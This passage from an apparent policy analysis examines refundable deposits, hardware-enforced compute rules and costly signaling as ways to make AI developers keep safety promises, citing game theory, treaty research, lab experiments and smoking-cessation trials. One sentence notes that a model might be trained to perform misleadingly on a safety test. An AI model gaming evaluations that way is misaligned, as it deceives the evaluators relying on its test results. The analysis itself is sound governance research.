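If a powerful state tried to seize its deposit back, the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. Patell and Guest point out that the attacker would therefore have to strike the host and its own adversary at the same time. A company has no army, but its government might pressure the host country to return the chips. Choosing a host country that depends little on that government would reduce this risk.

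### Hardware that enforces the promise

With a deposit, Alder can still break its promise, but it loses money if it does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would prevent some violations. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second processor that monitors the data and instructions passing in and out. The second processor could block any computation that broke a set of rules. The chip's owner could also commit to a rule that others could verify and that the owner could not remove for a fixed period.

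With such hardware, Alder's chips could encrypt a new model so that it ran only on approved test machines until the evaluator supplied a digital signature. Nobody would have to calculate a deposit, find a holder who could resist a bribe, or persuade a court to uphold a forfeiture. The rule would also be no weaker if the value of winning the race grew a hundredfold.

The commitment would still have an end date. Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants renew their commitments some time before the old ones expire, so that if one refuses, the others find out while its chips are still bound. They also consider the problem of who commits first. Programming chips to accept a rule only if a rival's chips did the same would be hard, but developers could take turns committing a small part of their stock. If Alder committed a tenth of its chips and Birch refused to follow, Alder would have restricted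 only that tenth.

This technology could take several years to develop, and it would probably cover only the systems that need the most computing power. Alder could also break the rule on ordinary chips if it had enough of them. The hardware could check a signature, but not whether the evaluator had done a good job. It could enforce a rule that a model be "safe" only if someone had turned that word into a precise technical test. Even then, a developer might train its model to perform misleadingly on the test, a problem that Petrie and colleagues regard as unsolved.

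A simpler use of the hardware would be to verify conduct without blocking anything. The second processors could record how much computation went into each model, and the totals could show whether a company had left room for a large hidden training run. Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement between states could survive on verification alone only if fast detection kept a cheater's chance of winning the race to 75 percent or less, the chance of catastrophe without coordination was at least 10 percent, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement.

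If losing the race is worth nothing, those figures are close to the break-even point. A cheater has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and then a 75 percent chance of winning 1.5, which is worth 1.01 on average, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, cheating would be worth 1.35. A deposit worth more than 0.35 could then remove the incentive to cheat, provided forfeiture were certain. The hardware's records would help prove the violation.

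## Whether posting a deposit reveals a developer's willingness to comply

Suppose Alder and Birch have found a trustworthy holder and agreed on a clear trigger, and Alder posts its $25 million deposit. Birch learns something about Alder's intentions from this only if a developer that planned to skip the test would have acted differently.

### When a costly choice is informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a costly choice reveals something about the person who makes it. In its main example, an employer can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some would produce 1 for the employer and others 2, and the employer pays each applicant what it expects that person to produce. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant 0.5.

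Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have 0.5 left after paying for the education, so he takes the lower wage of 1. A more productive applicant would have 1.25 left, so she gets the education. The employer has guessed correctly who is productive, so it has no reason to change its rule. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which people of different types choose differently. A person's type is the set of private characteristics that determine how they will behave. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units of education would sort the applicants equally well, though a higher one costs the productive applicants more.

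The same market can also settle into a pooling equilibrium, in which applicants of every type make the same choice. Suppose half the applicants are less productive, and the employer pays the average productivity of 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Everyone gets the education, because it raises the wage by 0.5 and costs at most 0.4. The employer therefore learns nothing from it about which applicants are more productive.

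A signal can separate types only if it is a greater burden for the less desirable type, and even that may not be enough. Spence points out that if applicants could buy only one unit or three, the less productive applicants would still buy one, and even the more productive applicants would not buy three. Deposits have the same problem when the smallest one that deters cheating is larger than the largest one an honest developer would post.

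A deposit can reveal a developer's willingness to comply only if it costs violators more than compliant developers, and a refundable deposit does. If financing costs 10 percent of the deposit, compliant developers have a 5 percent chance of wrongly forfeiting it, and violators have a 50 percent chance of being caught, a $1 billion deposit would cost a compliant developer $150 million on average and a violator $600 million. With perfect enforcement, the compliant developer would pay only the $100 million for financing.

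But how hard education is depends on the applicant, whereas the cost of a deposit depends on what the developer does later. A developer that sees no danger in haste could post $1 billion, keep its promise only to get the money back, and pay the same $150 million as one that is very afraid of an accident. Birch could then predict how Alder will behave without learning what Alder's managers believe. That may be enough for a single test, but the deposit is less useful for predicting what Alder will do about dangers the contract doesn't cover.

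### Which costs can separate careful developers from reckless ones

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make its intentions believable. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) notes that these differ in when the government bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost, which this table applies to an AI developer.

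| | The developer pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | Sunk cost: building a safety laboratory | Reducible cost: a deposit that it recovers by keeping its promise |
| Paid later | Instalment cost: running the laboratory every year | Hand-tying cost: a reputation that it loses by breaking a public promise |

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which a state pays for in advance and which reduces the damage it suffers in a later war. The state therefore recovers some of its money by fighting. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that a state gets its money back by showing restraint.

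In practice, a deposit combines several of these costs. The money at risk is a reducible cost, but the developer pays the interest whether or not it keeps its promise. If a bank guarantees the deposit and the developer pays nothing unless it breaks its promise, the forfeiture is a hand-tying cost. Combined costs can have different effects from each cost alone. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled mobilisation as both a sunk cost and a way of tying hands, and found that states may bluff, although they do not in models with only one of the two.

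Patell and Guest argue that costs a state bears regardless of its later conduct can't show that it is restrained. In their model, an adversary will start a preventive war unless the United States reassures it. Suppose war would cost the United States 10, and dominating the adversary would be worth 50 to an aggressive US government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept costs of up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate the adversary later. It would therefore match any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained government would accept.

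The same thing happens with Alder's safety laboratory. Suppose Birch will test its model only if it trusts Alder. Winning that trust raises Alder's earnings from $30 million to $60 million if its managers would never break their word, and to $80 million if they plan to cheat. Both kinds of manager would spend $25 million on a laboratory to win Birch's trust, but only the cheats would spend $40 million.

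The laboratory would be better evidence if it were worth more to a developer that planned to use it. But Patell and Guest note that making AI models follow their specifications is in developers' interests anyway, so research on this may have little value as a signal.

Making the cost depend on conduct helps, but it doesn't guarantee separation. In Patell and Guest's basic model, an aggressive government also posts a deposit, since the alternative is war. If the deposit is smaller than its gain from domination, it waits, dominates its adversary and loses the money. If the deposit is larger, it behaves well and gets the deposit back. The types separate only if an aggressive government would rather fight now than hold an advantage it can't use, perhaps because it expects its adversary to catch up. In the example, that prospect would have to be at least as bad as a war costing 10, and the deposit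 would have to be at least 60.

In Patell and Guest's model, a state that refuses to post a deposit faces war. An AI developer that refuses can race instead, and some developers may prefer racing to keeping a safety promise. Posting a deposit is therefore a more plausible sign of willingness to comply among developers than among the model's states.

### Three developers with different beliefs

Han and colleagues give every developer in a race the same probability of disaster. The following new calculation uses their payoffs but assumes that developers disagree about the danger. A cautious developer puts the probability of disaster at 0.9, a moderate one at 0.6 and an optimistic one at 0.2. Each is in a separate race with one partner, which will comply if both join a safety agreement and race otherwise. The deposit holder detects every violation, and financing the deposit costs nothing.

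| Developer | Joins and complies | Joins and cheats | Stays out, so both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (0.9) | 51 | 15.24 | 7.7 |
| Moderate (0.6) | 51 | 60.96 | 30.8 |
| Optimistic (0.2) | 51 | 121.92 | 61.6 |

These are the average payoffs per round that each developer expects. Without an agreement, all three race, including the cautious developer, which would earn only 0.6 by being safe while its partner raced. If joining requires only a promise, all three join, but only the cautious developer keeps its promise.

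Now suppose joining requires a deposit of 1,000. A cheat finishes the race in about 67 rounds, so losing the deposit costs it 15 per round. This reduces the moderate developer's payoff from cheating to about 46, so it complies. The optimistic developer still expects about 107 from cheating, so it joins and cheats. All three have posted the same deposit, so their partners can't tell which one will cheat.

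The optimistic developer will stay out only if it expects less from cheating and losing the deposit than the 61.6 it expects from racing openly. The deposit must therefore exceed (121.92 − 61.6) × 66.7, or about 4,021, which is 40 percent of the prize. The cautious and moderate developers would still post this much and comply. Their partners would then know that anyone who had posted would comply, but couldn't tell a cautious developer from a moderate one.

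This knowledge protects the optimistic developer's partner but doesn't make the race safer. With a deposit of 1,000, the optimist cheats while its partner acts safely. With a deposit above 4,021, the partner knows there is no agreement, so both race.

The separation also depends on developers caring about their average earnings per round. If they care about total earnings from a single race, the optimistic developer expects about 8,130 from cheating, 5,100 from complying and 4,110 from racing openly. It would rather comply than race openly, and a deposit above about 3,030 would make cheating worse than complying. All three developers would then post the deposit and be safe, but observers could not infer anything about their beliefs from the deposit.

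Observers may also put too much trust in a small deposit. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to rate, from 0 to 6, the credibility of a fictional country's threat to go to war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10. When the country could recover the cost by carrying out its threat, the average rating rose from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 with the low cost and 4.95 with the high one. For the other three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none.

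Quek suggests that people find it reasonable to believe someone who can get their money back by following through. But the ratings measure how much people believed a threat, not whether anyone kept a promise. If people judge safety deposits the same way, the optimistic developer could gain a lot of trust with a deposit of 1,000 that it expects to lose.

### What else a deposit may reflect

An agreement that offers its members private benefits will attract some developers who have no interest in safety. If members receive computing power or data worth 10 per round, the deposit needed to keep the optimistic cheat out rises from about 4,021 to 4,688. If the benefit is worth more than 10.6 per round, the optimist would rather comply than stay out, and a deposit above about 4,728 would stop it from cheating. The agreement would then restrain all three developers, but membership would no longer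 distinguish between them. Similarly, Spence argues that education may stop working as a signal if it is so productive that everyone invests heavily in it.

Observers can also mistake wealth for caution. In the earlier example of a violation worth $1 billion, the deposit had to exceed $2.222 billion. A developer that gained $500 million from the agreement and could finance a deposit at 5 percent would post up to $5 billion. An equally honest developer that paid 20 percent would post no more than $2 billion and would have to stay out. Observers might conclude that the richer developer was safer, when its only advantage was cheaper financing.

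Spence mentions house ownership as a comparable case in lending. A house costs far more than a borrower could gain by impressing a lender, so people don't buy one for that purpose. A lender can still learn something from an applicant's house ownership, even though the applicant didn't buy the house to send a signal. A very large safety deposit might likewise identify the companies that could afford it.

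*Resourced Authority* treats the size of a company's liability bond as a sign of its confidence that an AI agent will behave acceptably. But people in that paper also judge the agent on other evidence, including the company's track record, outside audits and the price of insurance. This evidence could help observers tell whether a large bond reflects confidence or wealth. Setting the deposit as a share of each company's value would also help, though companies of equal value may still pay very different rates to borrow.

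Developers may also disagree about how well the holder can detect violations. If the optimistic developer expects to get caught only one time in five, the deposit would have to exceed about 20,000, twice the prize, to keep it out. The moderate developer would cheat despite a deposit of 1,000 if it thought the holder missed half of all violations. A cautious developer might refuse to post anything for fear that an incompetent evaluator would wrongly accuse it. The depositors could therefore include the developers most confident of escaping detection.

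### What abstention shows

A developer may decline to post a deposit because it wants to race or because it expects its rivals to race. If its rival is safe, a developer that puts the probability of disaster at 0.7 earns 5.3 more per round by being safe than by racing. If its rival races, it earns 22.5 less per round by being safe. If its own choice doesn't influence its rival, it should bind itself unconditionally only if it is more than 81 percent sure that the rival will be safe. A developer that was 75 percent sure would therefore decline to post a deposit, even though it would rather be safe if its rival is.

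Refusing a reciprocal deposit is stronger evidence of a wish to race, because the developer would get its money back if its rival didn't join. But the developer might also refuse because it is short of cash, objects to the wording of the promise, or is following its lawyers' advice about competition law. It might also plan to be safe without joining. In Han and colleagues' results, developers that did this were the most common kind where the danger was highest.

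If a developer declines to post a deposit because it wants to race, its rivals at least know what to expect. Han and colleagues call this "honest" unsafe behaviour and contrast it with the dishonesty of a developer that commits and then cheats. In the three-developer example, the optimist's refusal to post 4,100 is more useful to its partner than its willingness to post 1,000.

Posting a deposit could become a routine cost of doing business that reveals nothing about a company's intentions. Suppose customers and governments assume that any company without a deposit is reckless, so every developer posts one to avoid suspicion. Nobody can then find out whether the assumption is true, because no company goes without a deposit. Spence describes how employers' beliefs can similarly persist when no applicant makes the choice that would test them.

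### When a developer changes after posting

Even a deposit that perfectly sorts developers by their beliefs on the day they post it may be misleading a year later. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. In their model, an adversary that has seen a convincing signal will still go to war if the government that sent it is too likely to become aggressive. The highest probability the adversary will accept is its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated, it will hold back only if the chance of the government becoming aggressive is 10 percent or less.

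The AI race has a similar limit. A developer that puts the probability of disaster at 0.7 needs to be at least 81 percent sure that its rival will be safe, so it can tolerate at most about a 19 percent chance that the rival will change its mind and race. That standard is hard to meet for a rival that might replace its chief executive, run short of money or lose its most safety-minded staff during a long race.

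A small change of belief could make a developer cheat, even if its managers and the size of the prize stay the same. When the moderate developer posts its 1,000, it puts the probability of disaster at 0.6 and would gain only 664 by cheating. If a few months without an accident persuade it that the probability is 0.56, its gain from cheating rises to about 1,070, which is more than its deposit, and it will break its promise.

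A laboratory that Alder built last year won't restrain managers who no longer care about safety. A deposit still makes cheating more expensive for them, and a larger deposit can deter them even after a larger change in their views. A deposit of 1,700 would restrain the moderate developer until its estimate fell just below 0.5.

Regular renewal would also give rivals more recent evidence. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can reassure adversaries that a government's aims haven't changed. If Alder had to decide every six months whether to renew its deposit, Birch would learn from a refusal that something had changed, though possibly too late if Alder was about to release its model.

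### Screening and constraining

Suppose ten developers can choose whether to post a deposit. Four post it and run their safety tests, and the other six do neither. Posting a deposit perfectly predicts compliance here, but an observer can't tell from this result whether the deposit changed anyone's conduct. The four might have run the tests anyway, in which case the deposit only screened the developers, or the deposit might have constrained all four, who would otherwise have skipped the tests.

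Political scientists have argued over the same problem with treaties. States usually comply with the treaties they sign, but in 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected to treating this as evidence that treaties are effective, because many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. States' high compliance may therefore be weak evidence that they would keep a more demanding promise.

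Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this question using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which member states agree not to restrict certain international payments. Beth Simmons had concluded in 2000 that committing to the article influenced what governments did. Von Stein replied that states that accept it differ from those that don't, in some ways that are hard to observe. For example, a government might accept the article because it already intends to keep payments free. Once von Stein tried to account for such differences, she found that screening explained compliance better than the commitment itself did.

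Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection was a real problem but rejected von Stein's conclusions. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that it screens is not evidence that it fails to constrain. They also objected that her statistical method relied on strong assumptions about how the data were distributed and was statistically inconsistent, meaning that it might not give the right answer even with unlimited data. They calculated that selection bias explained little of the difference between her results and those of the earlier study.

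Their theoretical point holds in the three-developer example. A deposit above 4,021 keeps the optimist out and constrains the moderate developer, which would cheat if it had only made a promise. The cautious developer complies without the threat of forfeiture once it knows that its partner will be safe. Someone who saw only who joined and who complied could not tell that the deposit was restraining only the moderate developer.

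The treaty research also suggests that choosing the right members doesn't determine how they will behave later. Warren and his co-authors found that when the party in power changed, in either direction, a government's likelihood of complying with its commitments on open capital markets changed too. This suggests that signing did not fully constrain governments. If signing only identified governments that favoured open markets, that information became less reliable once a different party took over.

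Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, argued that researchers can't credit a treaty with changing states' behaviour unless they account for states choosing whether to join. He proposed estimating how much each state favoured a treaty, then comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to sign. For AI developers, this would mean comparing depositors with non-depositors that had similar safety records and views beforehand. Close matches would be hard to find because there are so few leading developers.

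A more practical test is to see how a company behaves when its deposit changes. If Alder tested thoroughly with $50 million at stake and cut its tests short after the deposit fell to $10 million, the larger deposit was probably why it had tested thoroughly, provided nothing else important had changed. Experiments can go further by randomly assigning people deposits of different sizes.

How much the agreement should screen developers depends on its purpose. An agreement meant to make developers safer should attract companies that would otherwise cheat and require deposits large enough to stop them. But the more of these companies join, the less membership reveals about a developer's own attitude to danger. An agreement meant to identify developers that can be trusted without a deposit should discourage those companies from joining, even though they most need restraining.

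Learning that a developer is careful can also change what its rivals do. Suppose Alder would run its tests anyway. Birch puts the probability of disaster at 0.7 and is racing only because it doubts that Alder will be safe. If Alder's deposit raises Birch's confidence in Alder above 81 percent, Birch will choose to be safe as well. A study that compared depositors with everyone else would miss this benefit, because Birch changed its conduct without posting a deposit.

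## What experiments with voluntary deposits have found

Researchers have tested voluntary deposits in laboratories and in field trials. In the laboratory, small groups decide whether to commit themselves to a shared project, as competing AI developers might. In the field trials, smokers, savers and gym members stake money on their own behavior. These trials involve no rivals, but they make it easier to see who accepts a deposit and whether it changes what they do.

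### When groups post deposits

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested a mechanism much like Gerber and Wichardt's. Members got their deposits back if they kept their promise to contribute to a public good. The experiment varied how many people had to join before an agreement took effect.

When the agreement took effect only if everyone posted a deposit, groups earned almost as much as they could have by always cooperating. This is encouraging because, in theory, the same rule could also lead nobody to post, with each player expecting someone else to stay out. Groups could hardly have earned so much if this had happened often or if many members had broken their promises.

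The same deposits were far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, when the agreement needed only some of the group to join. The earlier five-player example, in which each player can contribute 10, suggests why. If three players join and all keep their promises, the group gains 30 of a possible 50. But people in ordinary public goods experiments often contribute around half of their money at first, even without an agreement. If all five players did that, the group would gain 25. The three-member agreement therefore adds only 5. If one member cheats, the group gains 20, which is less than it would have gained without the agreement.

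### Why staying out matters so much

People can avoid contributing by joining an agreement and breaking it, or by refusing to join. Aakre, Helland and Hovi (2016), in *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, gave participants both options and let them pay to punish one another. Punishing broken promises improved compliance significantly when participants could also punish staying out, but did not improve it otherwise.

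A deposit has the same limitation. It makes cheating unattractive, but a player who doesn't want to contribute can refuse to join, and a larger deposit won't prevent this.

Aakre and colleagues conclude that earlier evidence that enforcement works holds only where participation is compulsory or enforced by other means. They also found that participants were much more willing to pay for punishment when they could punish free riders both inside and outside the agreement. If AI developers behave similarly, a company that has kept its promise may be reluctant to spend money punishing another member's violation while an outsider races ahead unpunished.

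Requiring everyone to join solves this problem without separately punishing outsiders, which probably explains much of the difference between Cherry and McEvoy's two results.

*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments in which members of an agreement could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. This reduced overall contributions, partly because many members did not comply and partly because the cost of enforcement meant an agreement needed more members to be worthwhile.

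In the five-player example, each member of a three-player agreement gains 2. If inspections cost each member 3, the three would be better off with no agreement, and they would need a fourth member to make one worthwhile. For AI developers, even thorough audits would cost little compared with the sums at stake, but the cost of financing the deposits could also raise the number of members needed. The more an agreement costs to run, the more rivals must join to make it worthwhile, and each of them can then demand more for its consent.

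Some people also reject agreements that would benefit them. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) describes an experiment in which groups first chose how many members an agreement would need, and then each player decided whether to join. In theory, players who care only about their own earnings will choose the most efficient number and then form the agreement. Players who dislike inequality may insist on a larger agreement or block an efficient one, because they don't want others to benefit for free. The participants' behaviour was consistent with the second prediction.

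An AI company might refuse to join for a similar reason, and it would have stronger commercial grounds than the players in the experiment. If four of the five players join, each member gains 6 and the outsider gains 16. The outsider's extra 10 doesn't harm the members in a laboratory, but a rival developer could spend it on computing power and use that to win the race.

### Deposits too small to deter

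Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, tested an agreement in which members paid a refundable deposit when they joined. They found that the deposit could increase contributions and remained highly effective when participants were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Their results suggest that even a deposit smaller than the gain from cheating, and so too small to deter it, serves as a "coordination device". Presumably, participants who see others pay deposits become more confident that those others will contribute, and so contribute themselves.

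Another possible explanation is that a deposit can change a person's conduct without changing what they expect of anyone else. In the five-player example, a deposit of 3 reduces the gain from cheating from 6 to 3. Someone who cared only about money would still cheat. But someone who would give up 4 to avoid breaking a promise would cheat without the deposit and comply with the deposit in place.

The explanations lead to different predictions about AI developers. If small deposits work by coordinating expectations, they should help developers that would be safe if they were confident that their rivals would be. In the race model, a developer that puts the probability of disaster at 0.7 will be safe if it is at least 81 percent sure that its rival will be, so a small deposit that raised its confidence from 75 to 85 percent would be enough. At a probability of 0.6, however, a developer interested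 only in its earnings gains by cheating even if it is certain that its rival will be safe, so greater confidence doesn't help.

If small deposits work by adding to people's existing reluctance to cheat, they could also help at 0.6. The gain from cheating is then 664, so a deposit of 500 would be enough to deter a developer that valued its reputation, or its managers' consciences, at more than 164.

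### From laboratory groups to AI developers

Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, report that larger groups have more trouble setting up institutions, so the small number of leading frontier AI companies should make an agreement easier. But having few participants and the freedom to make agreements doesn't guarantee success. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) found that decentralised voluntary agreements failed to reduce emissions in a climate change experiment.

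Deposits are easier to administer in a laboratory than they would be in an AI race. The experimenter sees every contribution, so nobody has to detect a hidden violation or argue about what a promise meant. The experimenter also holds the deposits, and participants have little reason to fear that the experimenter will take a bribe or lose a lawsuit. Participants get their money back soon after they post it, while an AI developer might have to do without billions of dollars for years.

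Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, note that earlier research on deposits, including experiments that McEvoy and others published in 2025, has players post a single stake at the start and ignores the cost of waiting for its return. They propose that players instead add to their deposits after each round and get everything back at the end if nobody has broken the agreement. This lets each player build up a large stake while limiting the cost of waiting, however long the game lasts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Alder and Birch face, two or three rounds can be enough to sustain cooperation. But this is a mathematical result, and it assumes that everyone sees what everyone else has done in each round.

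The laboratory results for partial agreements are probably too optimistic for an AI race, where a single developer outside the agreement can win. Participants in public goods experiments also usually play several rounds, so a group can learn from a failed agreement and try again, while AI developers may have only one chance.

Company directors have lawyers and financial forecasts to guide them, so they may follow their incentives more closely than laboratory participants do. That would help an agreement that needs every serious rival to join and requires large deposits, because each developer then does best by posting a deposit and complying. It would make small deposits less effective, since they work only if people have some other reason to keep their promises.

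### Smokers who staked money on quitting

In the group experiments, people post deposits partly to influence one another, a motive that is absent in the trials with individuals. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account to help them quit. Participants paid money into the account over six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity.

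Only 11 percent of the smokers accepted the offer. The researchers had chosen at random which smokers to approach, so they could compare everyone who received the offer, including those who declined, with a control group. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, the whole improvement came from the 11 percent who accepted, and the account raised their chance of passing by about 27 points. This is a large effect, though about two thirds of those who opened an account still failed.

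A smoker could pass a scheduled test by quitting for a few days. The researchers therefore gave participants a surprise test after 12 months, long after the account holders had won or lost their money, and found that the improvement had lasted. An AI developer can also prepare for a scheduled inspection, so whoever holds the deposits would learn more from unannounced checks. The lasting effect may not carry over to developers, because the temptation to skip a safety test returns with every new model, whereas quitting smoking gets easier once the craving fades.

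### Separating the deposit from the person who accepts it

People who agree to stake money on quitting may be more determined than other smokers. If they succeed more often, the reason could be the deposit, their determination, or both. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial whose design could distinguish between these explanations.

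Researchers enrolled 2,538 people in a trial of incentives to quit smoking. The participants were employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their friends and relatives. Some received usual care, which was information and free aids for quitting. The researchers randomly offered the others either a reward of about $800 for quitting or a program that required a $150 deposit. Participants in the deposit program who quit got their deposit back along with a $650 reward. Some incentive programs treated people individually and others put them in groups of six, but this made little difference to how many quit.

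| | Reward | Deposit | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the program | 90% | 13.7% | Not applicable |
| Stopped smoking for six months, among everyone assigned | 15.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Stopped smoking for six months, among those who accepted | About 17% | About 52% | Not applicable |

The success rate was about 35 percentage points higher among people who accepted a deposit than among those who accepted a reward. But the two groups were very different, because nearly everyone offered the reward accepted it, including people with little hope of quitting, while only a small minority accepted the deposit.

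Because the researchers assigned people at random, about 13.7 percent of those offered a reward would presumably have accepted a deposit if offered one instead. Those people are the right comparison for the depositors, but nobody can identify them. Halpern's team therefore estimated their success with instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on the random assignment rather than people's own choices. Among people who would accept either program, the deposit raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points more than the reward did, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 22.8 points, so the true difference could be small or large. On the central estimate, most of the 35-point gap came from differences in who accepted each program.

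A simpler calculation compares the deposit with usual care. Offering the deposit raised the success rate from 6.0 to 10.2 percent. If it had no effect on those who declined, the whole 4.2-point increase came from the 13.7 percent who accepted, and their success rate must have risen by about 31 points. About 52 percent of them succeeded, so roughly 21 percent would have quit with usual care alone, more than three times the average rate. The deposit therefore seems to have both screened people, by attracting those who were unusually likely to quit, and constrained them, by making them much more likely to do so.

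Many smokers may have declined the deposit because they correctly judged that they were unlikely to succeed, which is the kind of sorting a deposit is meant to produce. Successful depositors stood to gain $650, but those who failed lost $150, so accepting made financial sense only for someone who thought they had at least a 19 percent chance of success. Even in the reward programs, only about 16 percent of participants succeeded.

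The rewards still helped more people quit, because so many more accepted them. Similarly, a strict promise backed by a large deposit may work very well for the AI developers that accept it but do less good overall than a milder promise that all the leading companies would sign.

### People who choose a commitment and then break it

Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) suggests that many people do not understand their own future behaviour, since those who did would seldom choose a deposit they were going to lose. John offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings contract with regular instalments, and those who accepted chose their own penalty for defaulting. The offer greatly increased savings on average, but 55 percent of those who accepted defaulted.

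John found most support for the explanation that people chose penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. People who seemed well aware of this weakness were less likely to accept the contract, while those who were only partly aware tended to accept a weak commitment and then break it.

John's savers may well have intended to comply, unlike the optimistic developer in the race model, which posts 1,000 and plans from the start to cheat. But a rival can't easily tell a developer that plans to cheat from a sincere one that underestimates how tempted it will be a year later, and either could do the same damage. So a developer's willingness to post a deposit of its own choosing is weak evidence that it will comply. It would be safer for the other members, or an independent body, to set the amount based on what the developer could gain by breaking its promise.

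Some people may accept commitments without having thought much about them. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,248 people could choose contracts that penalised them if they didn't go to the gym often enough, with no financial benefit if they did. Many accepted, and the contracts made them exercise significantly more.

The researchers also offered contracts that penalised people for going to the gym too often. Few people should want both kinds, yet about half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. Whether people accepted a contract had little to do with the severity of their self-control problems, actual or perceived. Giving participants information that made them more aware of these problems reduced demand for the contracts. Carrera and co-authors conclude that people's choices partly reflected mistaken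 beliefs and roughly random errors ("noise") in judging what a contract was worth to them.

This is evidence against clean sorting, but it doesn't show that deposits fail to change behaviour. The gym contracts increased exercise even though many of the people who chose them seem to have chosen badly. The researchers also estimated that offering the contracts left participants worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would produce the same increase in exercise more efficiently. An AI agreement could also pay developers for completing tests, though somebody would have to fund payments large enough to matter to them.

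### When the depositor is a company

A smoker accepts a deposit to control their own future behaviour, and it can be worthwhile even if nobody else does the same. A developer in a race may be able to keep its promise and still lose $20 million by testing while its rival skips the test, so its decision to post a deposit would depend on which rivals had joined. The acceptance rates of 11 and 13.7 percent are therefore very weak evidence of how many AI developers would post one.

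Companies can have something like a self-control problem. Managers who sign a safety promise may expect that they or their successors will come under pressure from investors just before a release. They might welcome a deposit that makes it harder to give in. John's results suggest that they should choose a larger deposit than they think they need.

A company is less likely than a gym member to sign two contradictory contracts, because lawyers and directors would review them. But the people who decide whether to keep its promise may not be the ones who lose the money. Suppose Alder's chief executive owns 2 percent of the company and will receive a $1 million bonus for an early launch. Skipping the test would gain Alder $20 million but forfeit its $25 million deposit, leaving the company $5 million worse off. The chief executive's share of that loss would be $100,000, far less than the bonus.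 For the deposit to deter the chief executive, Alder would have to remove the bonus or make it depend on the deposit's return.

The trials also measure success by averages. A deposit that helps a third of smokers quit is worth offering, because each person who quits benefits whatever the others do. In a race between AI developers, however, one developer that cheats may be enough to win the race or cause a disaster. If three developers post deposits and each has an independent 90 percent chance of complying, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will cheat.

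## Bonds and voluntary codes in other industries

The smokers and savers in the field trials staked small sums of their own money. Companies in several industries post bonds worth millions of dollars, though usually because a law or a customer requires it. These compulsory bonds can show whether the threat of losing money changes a company's conduct and whether the authorities carry out that threat, but they are a poor guide to which companies would post a bond voluntarily.

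| Arrangement | Compulsory or voluntary? | What a firm can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Coal reclamation bond | Compulsory for every mine | The bond, if the firm doesn't restore the land |
| Construction performance bond | Compulsory for builders who want federal contracts | Whatever the guarantor pays out and then recovers from the firm |
| Ethereum stake | Voluntary, but nobody can earn a validator's income without one | Part or all of the stake |
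| Responsible Care | Binding on members of a trade association that firms choose to join | At first, very little |

### Reclamation bonds in coal mining

An American coal company must post a bond before it can get a mining permit, to guarantee that it will restore the land. The company must regrade the site, replant it and show that the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas. If it fails, the regulator takes the bond and uses the money to finish the job. The federal rules in eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (July 2026) require a bond large enough to pay for the regulator to do all the work itself.

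A company that abandons a mine gains the money it would have spent reclaiming it. A bond of exactly that amount would leave the company indifferent between cleaning up and walking away. In practice the bond may be somewhat larger, because a regulator has to bring in machinery that the company already has on site. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a mine on Navajo land whose bond rose by $5.7 million, partly to cover the cost of moving equipment.

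The regulator returns the bond in stages. It can release 60 percent after the company has regraded the land, a further part once plants are growing, and the rest at the end of the waiting period. Suppose the bond is $10 million. After regrading, $4 million remains, and if the remaining work costs $3 million, the company still gains by finishing. But if polluted water then raises the cost to $6 million, the company would save $2 million by abandoning the work and forfeiting the bond. The law makes the company liable for the shortfall, but the regulator can collect little of it if the company is bankrupt.

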